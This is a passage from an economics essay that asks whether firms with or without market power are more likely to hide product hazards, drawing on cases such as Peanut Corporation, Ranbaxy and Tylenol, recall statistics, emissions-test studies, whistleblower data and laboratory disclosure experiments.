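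When an employee told peanut executive Stewart Parnell that a shipment was waiting for its test results, he replied, "Just ship it," according to KQED's *Peanut Exec Gets 28 Years in Prison for Deadly Salmonella Outbreak*. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a summary of the FDA's inspection findings, dates the batches that tested positive from June 2007 to September 2008, so Parnell's company hid the contamination for about a year and a half.

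Public health officials exposed the company. In November 2008 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) noticed a cluster of salmonella infections in several states. On 8 January 2009 the Minnesota health department traced the infections to a brand of peanut butter made by the company. FDA inspectors arrived at the plant the next day, and the first recall followed a day later. The CDC confirmed 714 illnesses, which may have contributed to nine deaths, and projected that the true number of cases exceeded 22,000.

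The company filed for bankruptcy within five weeks. Stewart Parnell was sentenced to 28 years in prison, his brother Michael to 20, and a quality manager to five (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*). Both brothers were still in prison when they lost an appeal in August 2025 (Food Safety News, *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers*, 2025).

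Stewart Parnell went to prison, but no executive of Purdue or General Motors did in the cases described earlier. The difference may be partly due to company size, because it is harder to prove what the head of a large company knew. Parnell ran a small company and dealt with the test results himself. The owner of a small firm can therefore face a much harsher personal penalty than the head of a large one, but that prospect did not deter Parnell.

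He may have thought that nobody would trace the illnesses to him. His products ended up in more than 3,900 foods sold by more than 200 other companies. Wittenberger and Dohlman cite research suggesting that health professionals identify and report fewer than 1 in 30 salmonella infections, and they note that outbreak investigations often remain unresolved. A small supplier whose name never appears on a packet can be harder to catch than a famous brand, so the record probably leaves out many small firms that successfully hid contaminated food.

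### A larger firm with the same hazard

ConAgra, a much larger food company, had salmonella in its Peter Pan peanut butter at another Georgia plant two years earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with a ConAgra subsidiary sets out the agreed facts. In October 2004, routine tests found salmonella in peanut butter made on two dates. ConAgra held back and destroyed the affected batches. Its staff identified several possible causes, including a leaking roof and an old roaster that heated peanuts unevenly, but the company did not finish the repairs until after people had fallen ill.

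ConAgra's tests then missed the salmonella for more than two years. The company did not know that some of the employees analysing the tests couldn't interpret the results properly. When the authorities traced an outbreak to the plant in February 2007, ConAgra stopped production at once and recalled all the peanut butter it had made there since January 2004. The CDC linked more than 700 illnesses and no deaths to the outbreak.

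ConAgra's subsidiary pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour that doesn't require proof of knowledge, and paid $11.2 million, including an $8 million fine. The Daily Herald calculated that the fine was 0.1% of ConAgra's market value. No individual faced charges, according to the Associated Press' *ConAgra pleads guilty to shipping tainted peanut butter*.

ConAgra fits neither column of the table. A prosecutor criticised it for continuing to ship in late 2006 before it had finished the repairs, but the agreed facts describe neglect rather than concealment of a known result. They also credit ConAgra with sharing with regulators and competitors what it learned about making peanut butter safely, although its lawyers helped negotiate that wording.

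The 2007 recall also means that Peanut Corporation knew peanut butter could carry salmonella when it began hiding its test results. Before the recall, food companies generally thought that finished peanut butter was unlikely to contain salmonella. Peanut Corporation's first known positive tests came four months after ConAgra's outbreak had made national news.

The two recalls had different effects on other peanut companies. In 2007 buyers could check the brand and number on the jar and choose another brand, and total production of peanut butter rose as manufacturers replaced the recalled stock. In 2009 shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained Peanut Corporation's ingredients. The main retail brands were not involved, but sales of jarred peanut butter still fell 22 percent in the four weeks to 24 January from a year earlier, according to an industry official quoted in Claims Journal's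 *U.S. Peanut Growers Reeling From Salmonella Woes, Recalls* (2009). Higher prices may explain part of the fall, and purchases were back to normal by April.

Buyers thus treated the same bacterium as one brand's problem in 2007 and as a problem across brands in 2009. Much of the damage in 2007 fell on ConAgra's own brand, whereas Peanut Corporation's rivals and customers shared the cost of its conduct. An anonymous supplier has less reputation to protect, which weakens the argument that competition disciplines firms by letting customers leave.

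### Ranbaxy and the race to file first

The Indian company Ranbaxy made generic drugs, which several firms can usually sell once a patent has lapsed. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a Fortune investigation based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, describes Ranbaxy as the sixth-largest maker of generics in the United States. Its worldwide sales of $2.3 billion were about 1 percent of the global generics market.

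A generic typically sells for about 5 percent of the original price once several firms make it. But US law gives the first company to successfully challenge a patent six months of exclusive sales, during which it can charge up to 80 percent of the brand's price. Ranbaxy had little lasting market power, but applying first could give it market power for those six months.

Faking data sped up Ranbaxy's drug applications. According to former employees, the company sometimes tested small research batches and told the FDA that they were the much larger batches the agency required. It also sometimes tested the brand-name drug in place of its own copy, which made the two appear to be the same.

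Ranbaxy admitted in its guilty plea that outside consultants had warned it in 2003 about problems with its testing (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*). In August 2004 its new head of research, Raj Kumar, asked a colleague, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators. Thakur's team found that only 8 of the 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000 had been fully and accurately tested.

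Late that year Kumar told five members of a board committee, including the chief executive and the chairman, that Ranbaxy had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and informing regulators. One of his slides read, "A short-term loss of revenue is better than a long-term losing proposition." The committee responded with silence, and Kumar resigned within two days. In December the FDA inspected one of the company's main factories and found nothing wrong.

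Thakur left Ranbaxy in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August. The agency believed him and sent inspectors in February 2006, but it gave the company almost three months' notice. The inspectors found that Ranbaxy routinely threw away raw data. The FDA also found that the company had run tests of how well drugs kept on the same day or within a few days of each other, but had reported them as several months apart. It went on submitting false dates for two drugs after it had supposedly corrected them. The trade journalist Rita Peters reports that Ranbaxy sold an acne drug for 13 months after a failed test.

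The public learned the outline of the fraud only from a court filing in 2008, nearly four years after the board committee heard Kumar's presentation. In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million settled civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives. Malvinder Singh, who became chief executive in 2006, has denied any impropriety.

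Meanwhile the FDA had let Ranbaxy keep its exclusive right to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. Ranbaxy sold $600 million worth in the first six months, more than the total penalty, though its profit on those sales would have been lower.

Eban doubts that anyone will ever know how many patients Ranbaxy harmed. The company mainly hid that it had no proof its drugs worked, and missing proof is harder to link to injuries than salmonella is. The FDA's commissioner said in 2008 that the samples his agency had tested met specifications, although its own tests had shown that the acne drug broke down well before its expiry date.

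Many firms sold generics, but competition did little to expose the fraud. Thakur, a former employee, reported it. He received more than $48 million under the law that rewards whistleblowers, but he had contacted the FDA almost two years before he learned that such rewards existed.

Even in a crowded industry, only a few firms may make a particular drug. When the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008, it exempted capsules of acyclovir, an antiviral, because of concerns about a shortage. A regulator can therefore depend on a firm that has little power in the industry as a whole.

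### Johnson & Johnson and the Tylenol recall

In 1982 Tylenol, made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, had more than a third of the US market for non-prescription painkillers. Rivals could sell the same active ingredient for less, so Tylenol's market power probably came from buyers' trust in the brand.

At the end of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that contained cyanide. Local investigators linked the deaths to Tylenol within about a day and warned the public. Johnson & Johnson recalled the suspect batch immediately. On 5 October it recalled all Tylenol capsules in the country, about 31 million bottles worth more than $100 million at retail prices.

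The contaminated Tylenol bottles had been made at different factories but all turned up around Chicago, so investigators concluded that somebody had tampered with them after they left the plants. Nobody has been charged with the killings. Johnson & Johnson did not conceal the poisonings, so it faced no penalty for concealment. It settled with the victims' families in 1991 on undisclosed terms. Tylenol's market share fell below 10 percent but recovered most of the loss within about a year, after the company introduced tamper-resistant packaging.

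The Tylenol recall is weaker evidence about concealment than its reputation suggests. The news was already public when the company acted, so it could choose only how much to recall. It also had no fault of its own to admit. A broad recall was expensive, but it protected the trust that Tylenol's high price depended on, as the reputation argument predicts.

The same company was less open when the fault was its own. In 2009 its McNeil division hired contractors to buy up Motrin, another painkiller, from shops because the tablets might not dissolve properly. The contractors were instructed not to mention a recall. McNeil announced a recall only after the FDA pressed it to do so, though Johnson & Johnson maintained that the agency had known about the purchases.

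Well-documented cases of prompt disclosure by firms with little market power are the hardest to find. Many of the 200 or so companies that recalled foods containing Peanut Corporation's ingredients must have fit this description. But like Johnson & Johnson, they were reacting to someone else's fault after officials had announced it. When a small firm reports a defect that only it knew about, it usually issues a short notice that few people read.

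### What the comparison can and cannot settle

Peanut Corporation shows that firms without market power also hide hazards. It had a tiny share of its market and its customers could go elsewhere, yet its owner shipped food that he knew was contaminated. Ranbaxy is a less clear example because it stood to gain a temporary monopoly by cheating. Its case suggests that the hope of gaining market power can encourage firms to conceal hazards.

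Dominant firms don't always conceal hazards either, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Tylenol recall involved a hazard that was already public. Merck withdrew Vioxx promptly after the APPROVe trial, but it had played down earlier evidence for years. A better example would be a dominant firm that found a serious fault in its own product, could have hidden it, and announced it at once.

These cases can't show how much market power changes the odds that a firm conceals a hazard. If 10 percent of firms with market power hid the hazards they discovered and 5 percent of other firms did, a researcher could easily find an example for every cell of the table, and the same would be true if the percentages were reversed. Adding more cases wouldn't help, because the number in each cell depends on which ones the researcher chooses to include.

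To estimate how often small and large firms conceal the hazards they find, a researcher would have to know how many of each discovered one, including those that kept it secret. The nearest practical substitute is to study all the firms in an industry, whether or not they were involved in a scandal, and look for signs of hidden hazards that don't depend on the firms' own reports.

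## Statistical studies of competition, recalls and exposure

### What a count of recalls leaves out

Researchers comparing whole industries usually count recalls, because regulators publish them, but the count leaves out every defect that a firm finds and doesn't announce. A firm that finds 20 defects and announces half of them has the same number of recalls as a firm that finds 10 and announces them all.

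A carmaker that has recalled a model in one country knows about the defect, so its failure to recall the same model in another country needs explaining. Geng and Shi (2024), in *Do multinationals discriminate?*, compared recalls of the same car models in the United States and China between 2004 and 2020. On average, carmakers recalled in China only 12 to 13 percent of the models they had recalled in the United States. In Taiwan, where carmakers must repeat any foreign recall that applies to local cars, the figure was above 74 percent between 2008 and 2016.

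Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since it was wider for cars built in China than for imported ones, and locally built cars may contain different parts. But the gap narrowed after a 2012 rule made carmakers report their foreign recalls to Chinese regulators, and it was smaller when China's official news outlets had covered the American recall. Differences in parts can't easily explain either pattern. The same firm seems to have decided whether to announce a fault partly according to who else was likely to find out.

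Geng and Shi did not test whether market power affected the gap. Most studies that do measure competition have data only on recalls that firms announced.

### Competition and drug recalls

Generic drug makers can't change what a drug contains, but they have some freedom over how they make it. US rules require them to train their staff, for example, but don't specify how thoroughly. When competition pushes prices down, training and checking are obvious places to save money.

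In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) tested whether competition affects drug recalls. They measured competition with the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved drugs, which distinguishes original drugs from generic ones. Their data covered 939 recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018), an article from Wowak's university.

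The FDA sorts recalls by severity. Class 1 and Class 2 recalls involve faults that could kill patients or do them medically reversible harm, so firms have little choice but to act. Class 3 recalls involve minor problems, such as small labelling errors, and managers have more say over whether to issue them. Ball and colleagues found that more competition was associated with more Class 1 and Class 2 recalls and fewer Class 3 recalls.

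If competition only made manufacturing more careless, both kinds of recall should have increased. Suppose that firms with few competitors produce 100 severe and 100 mild faults, and recall 90 and 60 of them. Firms with many competitors cut corners and produce 120 of each. At the same recall rates, they would issue 108 severe recalls and 72 mild ones. If they issue only 48 mild recalls, they are recalling 40 percent of their mild faults instead of 60 percent. Roddel reports that the researchers suspect competitive pressure leads generic drug makers to under-report in this way.

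Other explanations are possible. A firm that spends less on checking its products will miss more of its mild faults and so can't announce them. Makers of original drugs may also recall products for trivial reasons to protect a brand name, which would make generic makers look secretive by comparison. Competition might also change the mix of faults.

The evidence that firms kept quiet about faults also covers only minor ones. A firm that ignores a misprinted label may still recall a contaminated drug. The increase in severe recalls suggests that competition made drugs more dangerous, but it can't show whether firms were hiding other severe faults.

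A study covering more industries suggests the opposite. In a preliminary draft, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) analysed 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer products by listed companies between 2006 and 2010. Firms with larger market shares, or in more concentrated industries, were more likely to recall a product. Kini and colleagues interpret recalls as quality failures and conclude that market power allows firms to offer lower quality.

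But their result could also mean that firms with large shares are more open about their faults, or that regulators and customers watch them more closely. Market share and concentration are also imperfect measures of market power. Ball and colleagues, by contrast, studied one industry, where a new competitor often sells a near-identical drug. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, in *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research on recalls, point out that no meta-analysis has yet combined the findings on what causes recalls, and that all the marketing studies they reviewed come from the United States.

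Kini and colleagues also found that a recalling firm's shares lost 1.72 percent on average, or about $286 million, over the 11 days around the announcement. Rivals' shares fell slightly too. Some rivals gained customers, but investors seem to have worried more that regulators would tighten the rules for everyone or that buyers would distrust the whole category. If firms usually gain nothing from a rival's recall, they have less reason to look for one another's hazards.

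### How carmakers time their recalls

A firm that intends to announce a hazard can still choose when to do so. *Hiding in the Herd*, by Ball, Wowak and three other researchers, covers 3,117 car recalls over 48 years. It found that 73 percent came in clusters, in which one recall seemed to prompt others soon after. Share prices fell more for the firm that recalled first than for those that followed. A carmaker that knows of a defect therefore has a reason to wait until a competitor announces a recall.

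Clusters could also form without any strategy. Several carmakers may buy the same faulty part, or one firm's recall may prompt the others to check their own cars. To tell whether a firm had been holding back a recall or had only just found the defect, a researcher would need to know when the firm discovered it. Wowak told the Mendoza School of Business that the US car-safety regulator, unlike the FDA, doesn't require firms to report that date. She argued that requiring it would discourage carmakers from delaying. Such a rule might have made it harder for General Motors to keep the ignition-switch problem outside its formal recall process.

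Regulators' investigations provide a clearer starting date for measuring delay. Eilert and colleagues (2017) examined 381 investigations of possible car defects in the United States and found that carmakers took longer to issue recalls when the problem was more severe. Severe problems may be harder to diagnose, but the hiding rule predicts the same pattern if they cost more to disclose.

Delays were longer for more severe defects, but the increase was smaller for brands with a strong reputation for reliability. This fits the argument that a firm with a trusted name has more to lose if customers catch it stalling, although reliable brands may also have faults that are easier to find. Because the regulator was already investigating in every case, the study can't show how either kind of brand behaves when nobody else suspects a defect.

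Debt can also affect when firms announce recalls. *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (Xie, 2018) found that carmakers delayed large safety recalls when they had long-term debt to refinance, presumably because bad news would make borrowing more expensive. The regulator did not time its investigations around these debts, so its actions probably did not cause the delays. Kini and colleagues found that heavily indebted firms were more likely to have recalls, perhaps because they had cut costs. Firms short of money may therefore have both more hazards and more reason to delay announcing them. Such firms need not have market power, and a very profitable firm may find it easier to borrow after bad news.

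*Before It's Too Late* comes closest to testing the effect of profit margins. In its model, a manufacturer considers delaying a recall when it notices the defect early in the product's life, media coverage of a recall would badly damage sales, and its margin is high compared with the cost of the recall. Data from the car industry supported these predictions. This agrees with the version of the hiding rule with a fixed penalty, since a firm that earns more on each car loses more by warning buyers.

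The model also predicts that a firm willing to delay will put less effort into investigating. High margins could therefore keep a firm from discovering hazards as well as from disclosing them, and an outsider who later searched its files would find little evidence of concealment.

### Garages that pass polluting cars

Researchers can use emissions tests to estimate how often firms falsify results, without needing the firms to confess. In New York State, private garages test cars for the government. The state sets the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's business, including repairs worth far more than the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

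The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets indicators that show whether the computer has had time to recheck the car. At the time, a car from 1996 to 2000 could pass with up to two of these indicators reset, and a newer car with no more than one, so it was easier to fake a pass for an older car.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. About 93 percent of cars passed overall.

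| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |

The overall effect is small. On average, each extra rival led garages to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had about six rivals.

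The pattern is hard to explain without cheating. If better repairs in busy areas explained it, newer cars should have benefited too. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of cities and universities, had no customers to lose, so they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They needed customers and could not attract them by charging less for a test, and 40 percent of them stopped offering tests within a year. Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages, received no extra leniency. Here, a garage with loyal customers had less reason to cheat than one whose customers could easily leave. This supports Shleifer's argument that competition can spread misconduct.

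But the garages' customers wanted the false result, and other people breathed the polluted air. The finding probably applies best to hazards that harm bystanders. A patient does not want a drug company to hide a heart risk, so a company can't win that patient's business by offering to hide it.

Car exhaust is also a hazard for bystanders, and carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used emissions measured on the road, which were more reliable than laboratory results because Volkswagen had fitted devices that detected a test and changed how the car behaved. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers, and concluded that fierce competition led to more cheating. The German carmakers' agreement on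 AdBlue shows that cooperation can also keep exhaust dirtier, so reducing competition would not necessarily have solved the problem.

### Health insurers that publish their quality

Jin studied health maintenance organisations (HMOs), American insurers that generally pay only for care from their own network of doctors. Customers therefore find it hard to judge the quality of that care before joining. From 1991, an HMO could choose whether to have the National Committee for Quality Assurance, an independent non-profit, inspect it. The application cost $10,000 and the preparation another $20,000 to $90,000. The committee published the outcome even when it refused accreditation.

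Jin, in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, found that only 36 percent of HMOs had applied by the end of 1998, though these covered 69 percent of HMO patients. If the unravelling argument held perfectly, almost every good HMO would have applied. Each additional competitor made an HMO about 10 percent less likely to apply at any given time.

Competition had a mixed effect on disclosure, however. Counties with more HMOs tended to see their first accreditation application earlier and were more likely to have at least one applicant, but a smaller share of their HMOs applied. Jin's explanation is that HMOs used accreditation to stand out, and once some had it, others could do better by appealing to customers who cared less about it.

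Suppose each HMO has a 50 percent chance of applying for accreditation in a county with two HMOs, and a 30 percent chance in a county with ten. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one applies is 75 percent in the first county and about 97 percent in the second. Customers who care about quality are then more likely to find an accredited HMO where there is more competition, even though each HMO there is less likely to apply.

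Jin's result agrees with Levin and colleagues' prediction that competing sellers disclose less, but she warns that it doesn't prove competition was the cause. HMOs that were willing to disclose may have preferred to expand into areas with few competitors. The HMOs that didn't apply weren't necessarily hiding anything either, since they may not have known how they would score. The study is better evidence about how firms advertise good quality than about how they handle a known danger.

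### Who exposes corporate wrongdoing

Recalls and accreditation depend largely on what firms choose to reveal. Dyck, Morse and Zingales instead studied who brought 216 alleged frauds at large US companies to light. They read roughly 800 news articles for each case to identify who first started the exposure. For Enron they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the reporter gets the credit, so the study may undercount the frauds that employees exposed.

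| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

These shares come from the October 2009 version of the study by Dyck and colleagues. They differ by up to four percentage points from those in the 2007 draft, so small differences between groups mean little. The media's share rose to 24 percent when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. Journalists who broke these stories were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job, and a big scandal makes a better story. Reporters may therefore be more useful against a dominant firm than against a small one that few readers have heard of.

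Employees and industry regulators are good at exposing fraud because they come across evidence in their normal work, whereas outside investors have to search for it. Auditors also come across evidence, but those who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. Their share of cases rose from 6 to 24 percent after 2002, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. Reformers could similarly require a firm's outside testers to report the product hazards they find.

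Employees withheld their names in 45 percent of the cases they exposed. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent alleged that the company had fired them, forced them to resign or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not speak out again. These are the employees' own accounts, and the companies may have disagreed. They also exclude employees who stayed silent, to whom the risks may have looked even worse.

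Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. The US government pays many health care bills, and employees who report fraud can often claim a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Whistleblowers who won such claims received an average of $46.7 million. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

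The reward law applies only to frauds against the government. It covered Ranbaxy's drugs because government programmes had paid for them. An employee who discovers a hazard in a product that only private customers buy can't claim a reward under that law, however many people the product might injure.

### Whether few employers would silence staff

Retaliation costs an employee more when few other firms could hire her. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year and loses her job after reporting a hazard. If 20 other firms need her skills, she might find similar work within six months and lose $100,000. If only one other firm needs them, and it prefers not to hire someone who exposed her last employer, she may have to leave the field. If she then earned $120,000 a year for ten years, she would lose $800,000.

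Staying anonymous may also be harder in a small field, because fewer people could have known the fact that came out. Employees who hope to work for the other firms have a reason to stay on good terms with them. If the whole industry shares the hazard, those firms may be as reluctant to hire the person who revealed it as her current employer is to keep her.

A firm with market power may still have to compete for staff. A company that dominates hospital records software, for example, may employ programmers whom hundreds of other businesses would hire.

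Large firms also have more employees who might speak out, and a specialist whom the firm can't replace may be able to complain safely. Employees can be afraid to speak out even when their industry has other employers. The General Motors employee who was reluctant to press safety concerns worked in an industry with several other large carmakers.

Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries, but they did not compare industries with many employers to industries with few. Their results show that employees respond to what they stand to gain, and suggest that those who speak out often lose their jobs. This makes it plausible that a shortage of other jobs would keep staff silent, but the results don't show how large the effect would be. If it is large, persuading the same person to speak would take a bigger reward in an industry with few employers. The engineer's reward would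 have to cover a loss of $800,000 instead of $100,000, even after she discounts it for the chance that her claim fails.

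## Laboratory experiments on hiding bad news

Researchers who count recalls have to guess how many hazards firms never announced. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher tells each seller how good its product is, so she knows which sellers hid bad news. She also sets the number of rivals each seller faces, which Jin could not do in the study of health insurers.

### The basic disclosure game

In the simplest game, a computer gives a seller a secret number from 1 to 5, which stands for the quality of a product. The seller can show the buyer the number or stay silent, but can't lie. The buyer knows that all five numbers are equally likely and that the seller has seen one. If the seller stays silent, the buyer has to guess. Buyers earn more the closer their guess is to the true number, and sellers earn more the higher the guess.

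Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that sellers showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and that many buyers weren't suspicious enough of silence. If buyers had reasoned as the unravelling argument assumes, every seller with a 2 or more would have shown it, and buyers would have taken silence to mean a 1. Sellers' forecasts of buyers' guesses were accurate on average and closely related to how much the sellers withheld.

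Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran a version of this game with one seller and one buyer, as a baseline for a second version with two sellers. The 173 participants at the University of Nottingham, mostly undergraduates, played 30 rounds and got no feedback on results between rounds. In the baseline, sellers stayed silent 93 percent of the time when their number was 1, 75 percent when it was 2, and 29 percent when it was 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 nearly always showed it. Buyers' guesses about silent sellers averaged 2.29, about a quarter above the actual average of 1.85.

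That error made hiding a 2 worthwhile. Under Sheth's payment formula, a guess of 2.29 earns the seller about 29 points, compared with 17 for showing a 2 and 57 for showing a 3. So the sellers who hid a 3 made a mistake, but most who hid a 2 did not.

Sheth also asked buyers how often they thought sellers showed each number. They were about right for low numbers but underestimated how often sellers showed middling ones. A buyer who thinks that sellers often hide a 4 will take silence as a possible 4. For example, if sellers show a 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 7, 25, 71, 91 and 97 percent of cases, the average hidden number is about 1.8. A buyer who thinks the last three figures are 50, 60 and 70 percent will expect an average of about 2.4. Buyers in the baseline also guessed higher than their own stated beliefs implied, so they didn't fully act on their suspicion.

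Buyers seem to become more suspicious with experience. Jin and colleagues found too little suspicion "in the absence of repeated feedback", meaning that buyers were not told the true number after each guess. Buyers may need a lot of feedback, since their trust survived many rounds of it according to a description of an earlier version of the study. Sheth cites a 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which buyers gradually learned to assume the worst. Even Sheth's buyers, who got no feedback, lowered their guesses by about half a point over the 30 rounds.

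People who buy dangerous products rarely get this kind of practice. A patient who has a heart attack doesn't learn the same day what the drug company knew, and most people don't face the same decision 30 times.

### Adding a second seller

In Sheth's second version, two sellers each had their own number and decided separately whether to show it. The buyer saw both decisions, guessed any hidden number, and named a preferred seller. That seller had a 75 percent chance of being the one who earned money that round, and the other had a 25 percent chance.

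| Seller's number | Shown with one seller | Shown with two sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Adding a rival raised disclosure by 7 to 8 percentage points overall, and the increases were statistically significant for sellers with quality levels 2, 3 and 4. Sellers with the worst quality, 1, hid it more than 90 percent of the time in both versions.

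Competition did not make buyers more suspicious. The hidden numbers were lower on average with two sellers, at 1.62, but buyers still guessed 2.23. They overrated silent sellers by 0.62, compared with 0.44 when there was one seller. Seeing one seller's number did not change how buyers judged the other's blank. Buyers still earned more with two sellers, because they faced silent sellers less often and could choose the seller who had shown a number. When Sheth removed the benefit of choosing, a smaller gain remained, but it was only marginally significant.

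Sellers had a strong incentive to disclose in this game. When one seller showed a 2 and the other stayed silent, buyers preferred the seller who showed the 2 in 74 of 78 cases. But Sheth paid buyers for accuracy, not for getting a good product, so a proven 2 was worth as much to them as a proven 5. A shopper who learns that one heater is slightly dangerous might well buy another whose maker has said nothing. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much competition rewards a firm for admitting a hazard.

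Jin found that health insurers with more competitors were less likely to seek accreditation. Sheth suggests that insurers could attract customers in other ways, such as lower prices or a local reputation, while the laboratory players could compete only by disclosing.

### Four sellers with ten pieces of evidence

Firms usually publish some of their results, rather than all or none. Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, reports an experiment, conducted with Penczynski, that gives sellers this option. Each seller has a product worth between 200 and 1,000 points and knows its exact value. The seller also has ten test results scattered around that value, about two thirds of them within 100 points of it, and chooses which to publish. The buyer sees the published results and makes a bid. Under the payment rules, buyers do best by bidding what they think the product is worth,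 while sellers gain from higher bids.

In one version a buyer faced a single seller, and in the other four buyers each chose among four sellers. The 160 participants were students in Mannheim.

| Average per round | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Test results published, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Sellers who published all ten | 7% | 20% |
| Amount buyers took off the published average | 67 points | 14 points |
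| Amount by which buyers bid too much | 6 points | 25 points |
| Buyers' earnings | 40 points | 43 points |

For a product worth 500, a seller without rivals published results averaging about 573, and the buyer, suspecting that the results were selected, bid 506. With four sellers, the one the buyer chose published results averaging about 539, but the buyer discounted them so little that the bid was 525. Competition made sellers more open, but it also made buyers more gullible, and they ended up hardly better off.

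Zhang tried to find out why, using 93 new participants who acted only as buyers and saw evidence from the earlier sessions. Buyers were just as trusting when their bids no longer affected any seller, so they weren't returning a favour. They were also just as trusting when the experiment assigned them a seller, so a feeling of control didn't explain it. In a third game, buyers saw four sellers whose evidence came from the version without rivals and was much more selective. They still took off less than one point on average, and overbid by about 56 points.

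Those tests did not settle the cause. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, have since traced it to how the experimenters described the game. Merely calling a situation competitive made buyers less careful. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel protected, as drivers may when they wear seat belts. A firm could exploit this by making its market look more competitive than it is.

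Both experiments found that competition increased disclosure, but only Sheth found a clear gain for buyers. This is probably because buyers in Sheth's game had nothing left to infer once they saw a number, while Zhang's buyers had to judge how selective each seller had been. Doctors who read the published trials of Vioxx faced the same problem as Zhang's buyers.

### Evidence that buyers don't know about

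Zhang also let sellers buy five more test results for a small fee. Buyers knew about this option but could not see who had used it. Sellers bought the extra results about a third of the time, mostly to have more to choose from. Only 13 of the 212 sellers who bought them published more than ten results and so revealed the purchase. Publishing exactly ten was the most common choice, which made a seller appear to be hiding nothing.

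Buyers facing a single seller allowed for this fairly well. They took off 73 points, and their bids were on average within 2 points of the true value. With four sellers, they still bid 19 points too much. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, likewise found that buyers became, if anything, more suspicious when they weren't sure how much evidence the seller had. But the experimenters had told these buyers that extra evidence might exist. Doctors had no similar warning about the trial comparing Vioxx with Celebrex that Merck kept in its files.

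Requiring full disclosure may not solve the problem. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, made reporting compulsory in a laboratory game and found that sellers could have a strategic reason to obscure information by making their reports needlessly complicated.

### Products that buyers can't judge even after use

In the games so far, a seller can prove how good the product is, but many hazards are harder to verify. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't tell, even after using it, whether its quality was right. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it, but a driver whose car works again may never know whether it needed the expensive repair. Similarly, someone who has a heart attack after taking a painkiller may never know whether the drug caused it.

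*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment with 936 participants that tested what makes markets work when the seller knows which treatment the buyer needs and the buyer does not. The seller can undertreat, by supplying something too weak to solve the problem, or overtreat, by supplying more than the buyer needs. Buyers who expect this may refuse to buy.

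In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough. Liability requires the seller to provide a treatment that solves the buyer's problem, and verifiability lets the buyer check which treatment the seller supplied. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference to efficiency (buyers' and sellers' total gains), while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Letting sellers build a reputation also made little difference.

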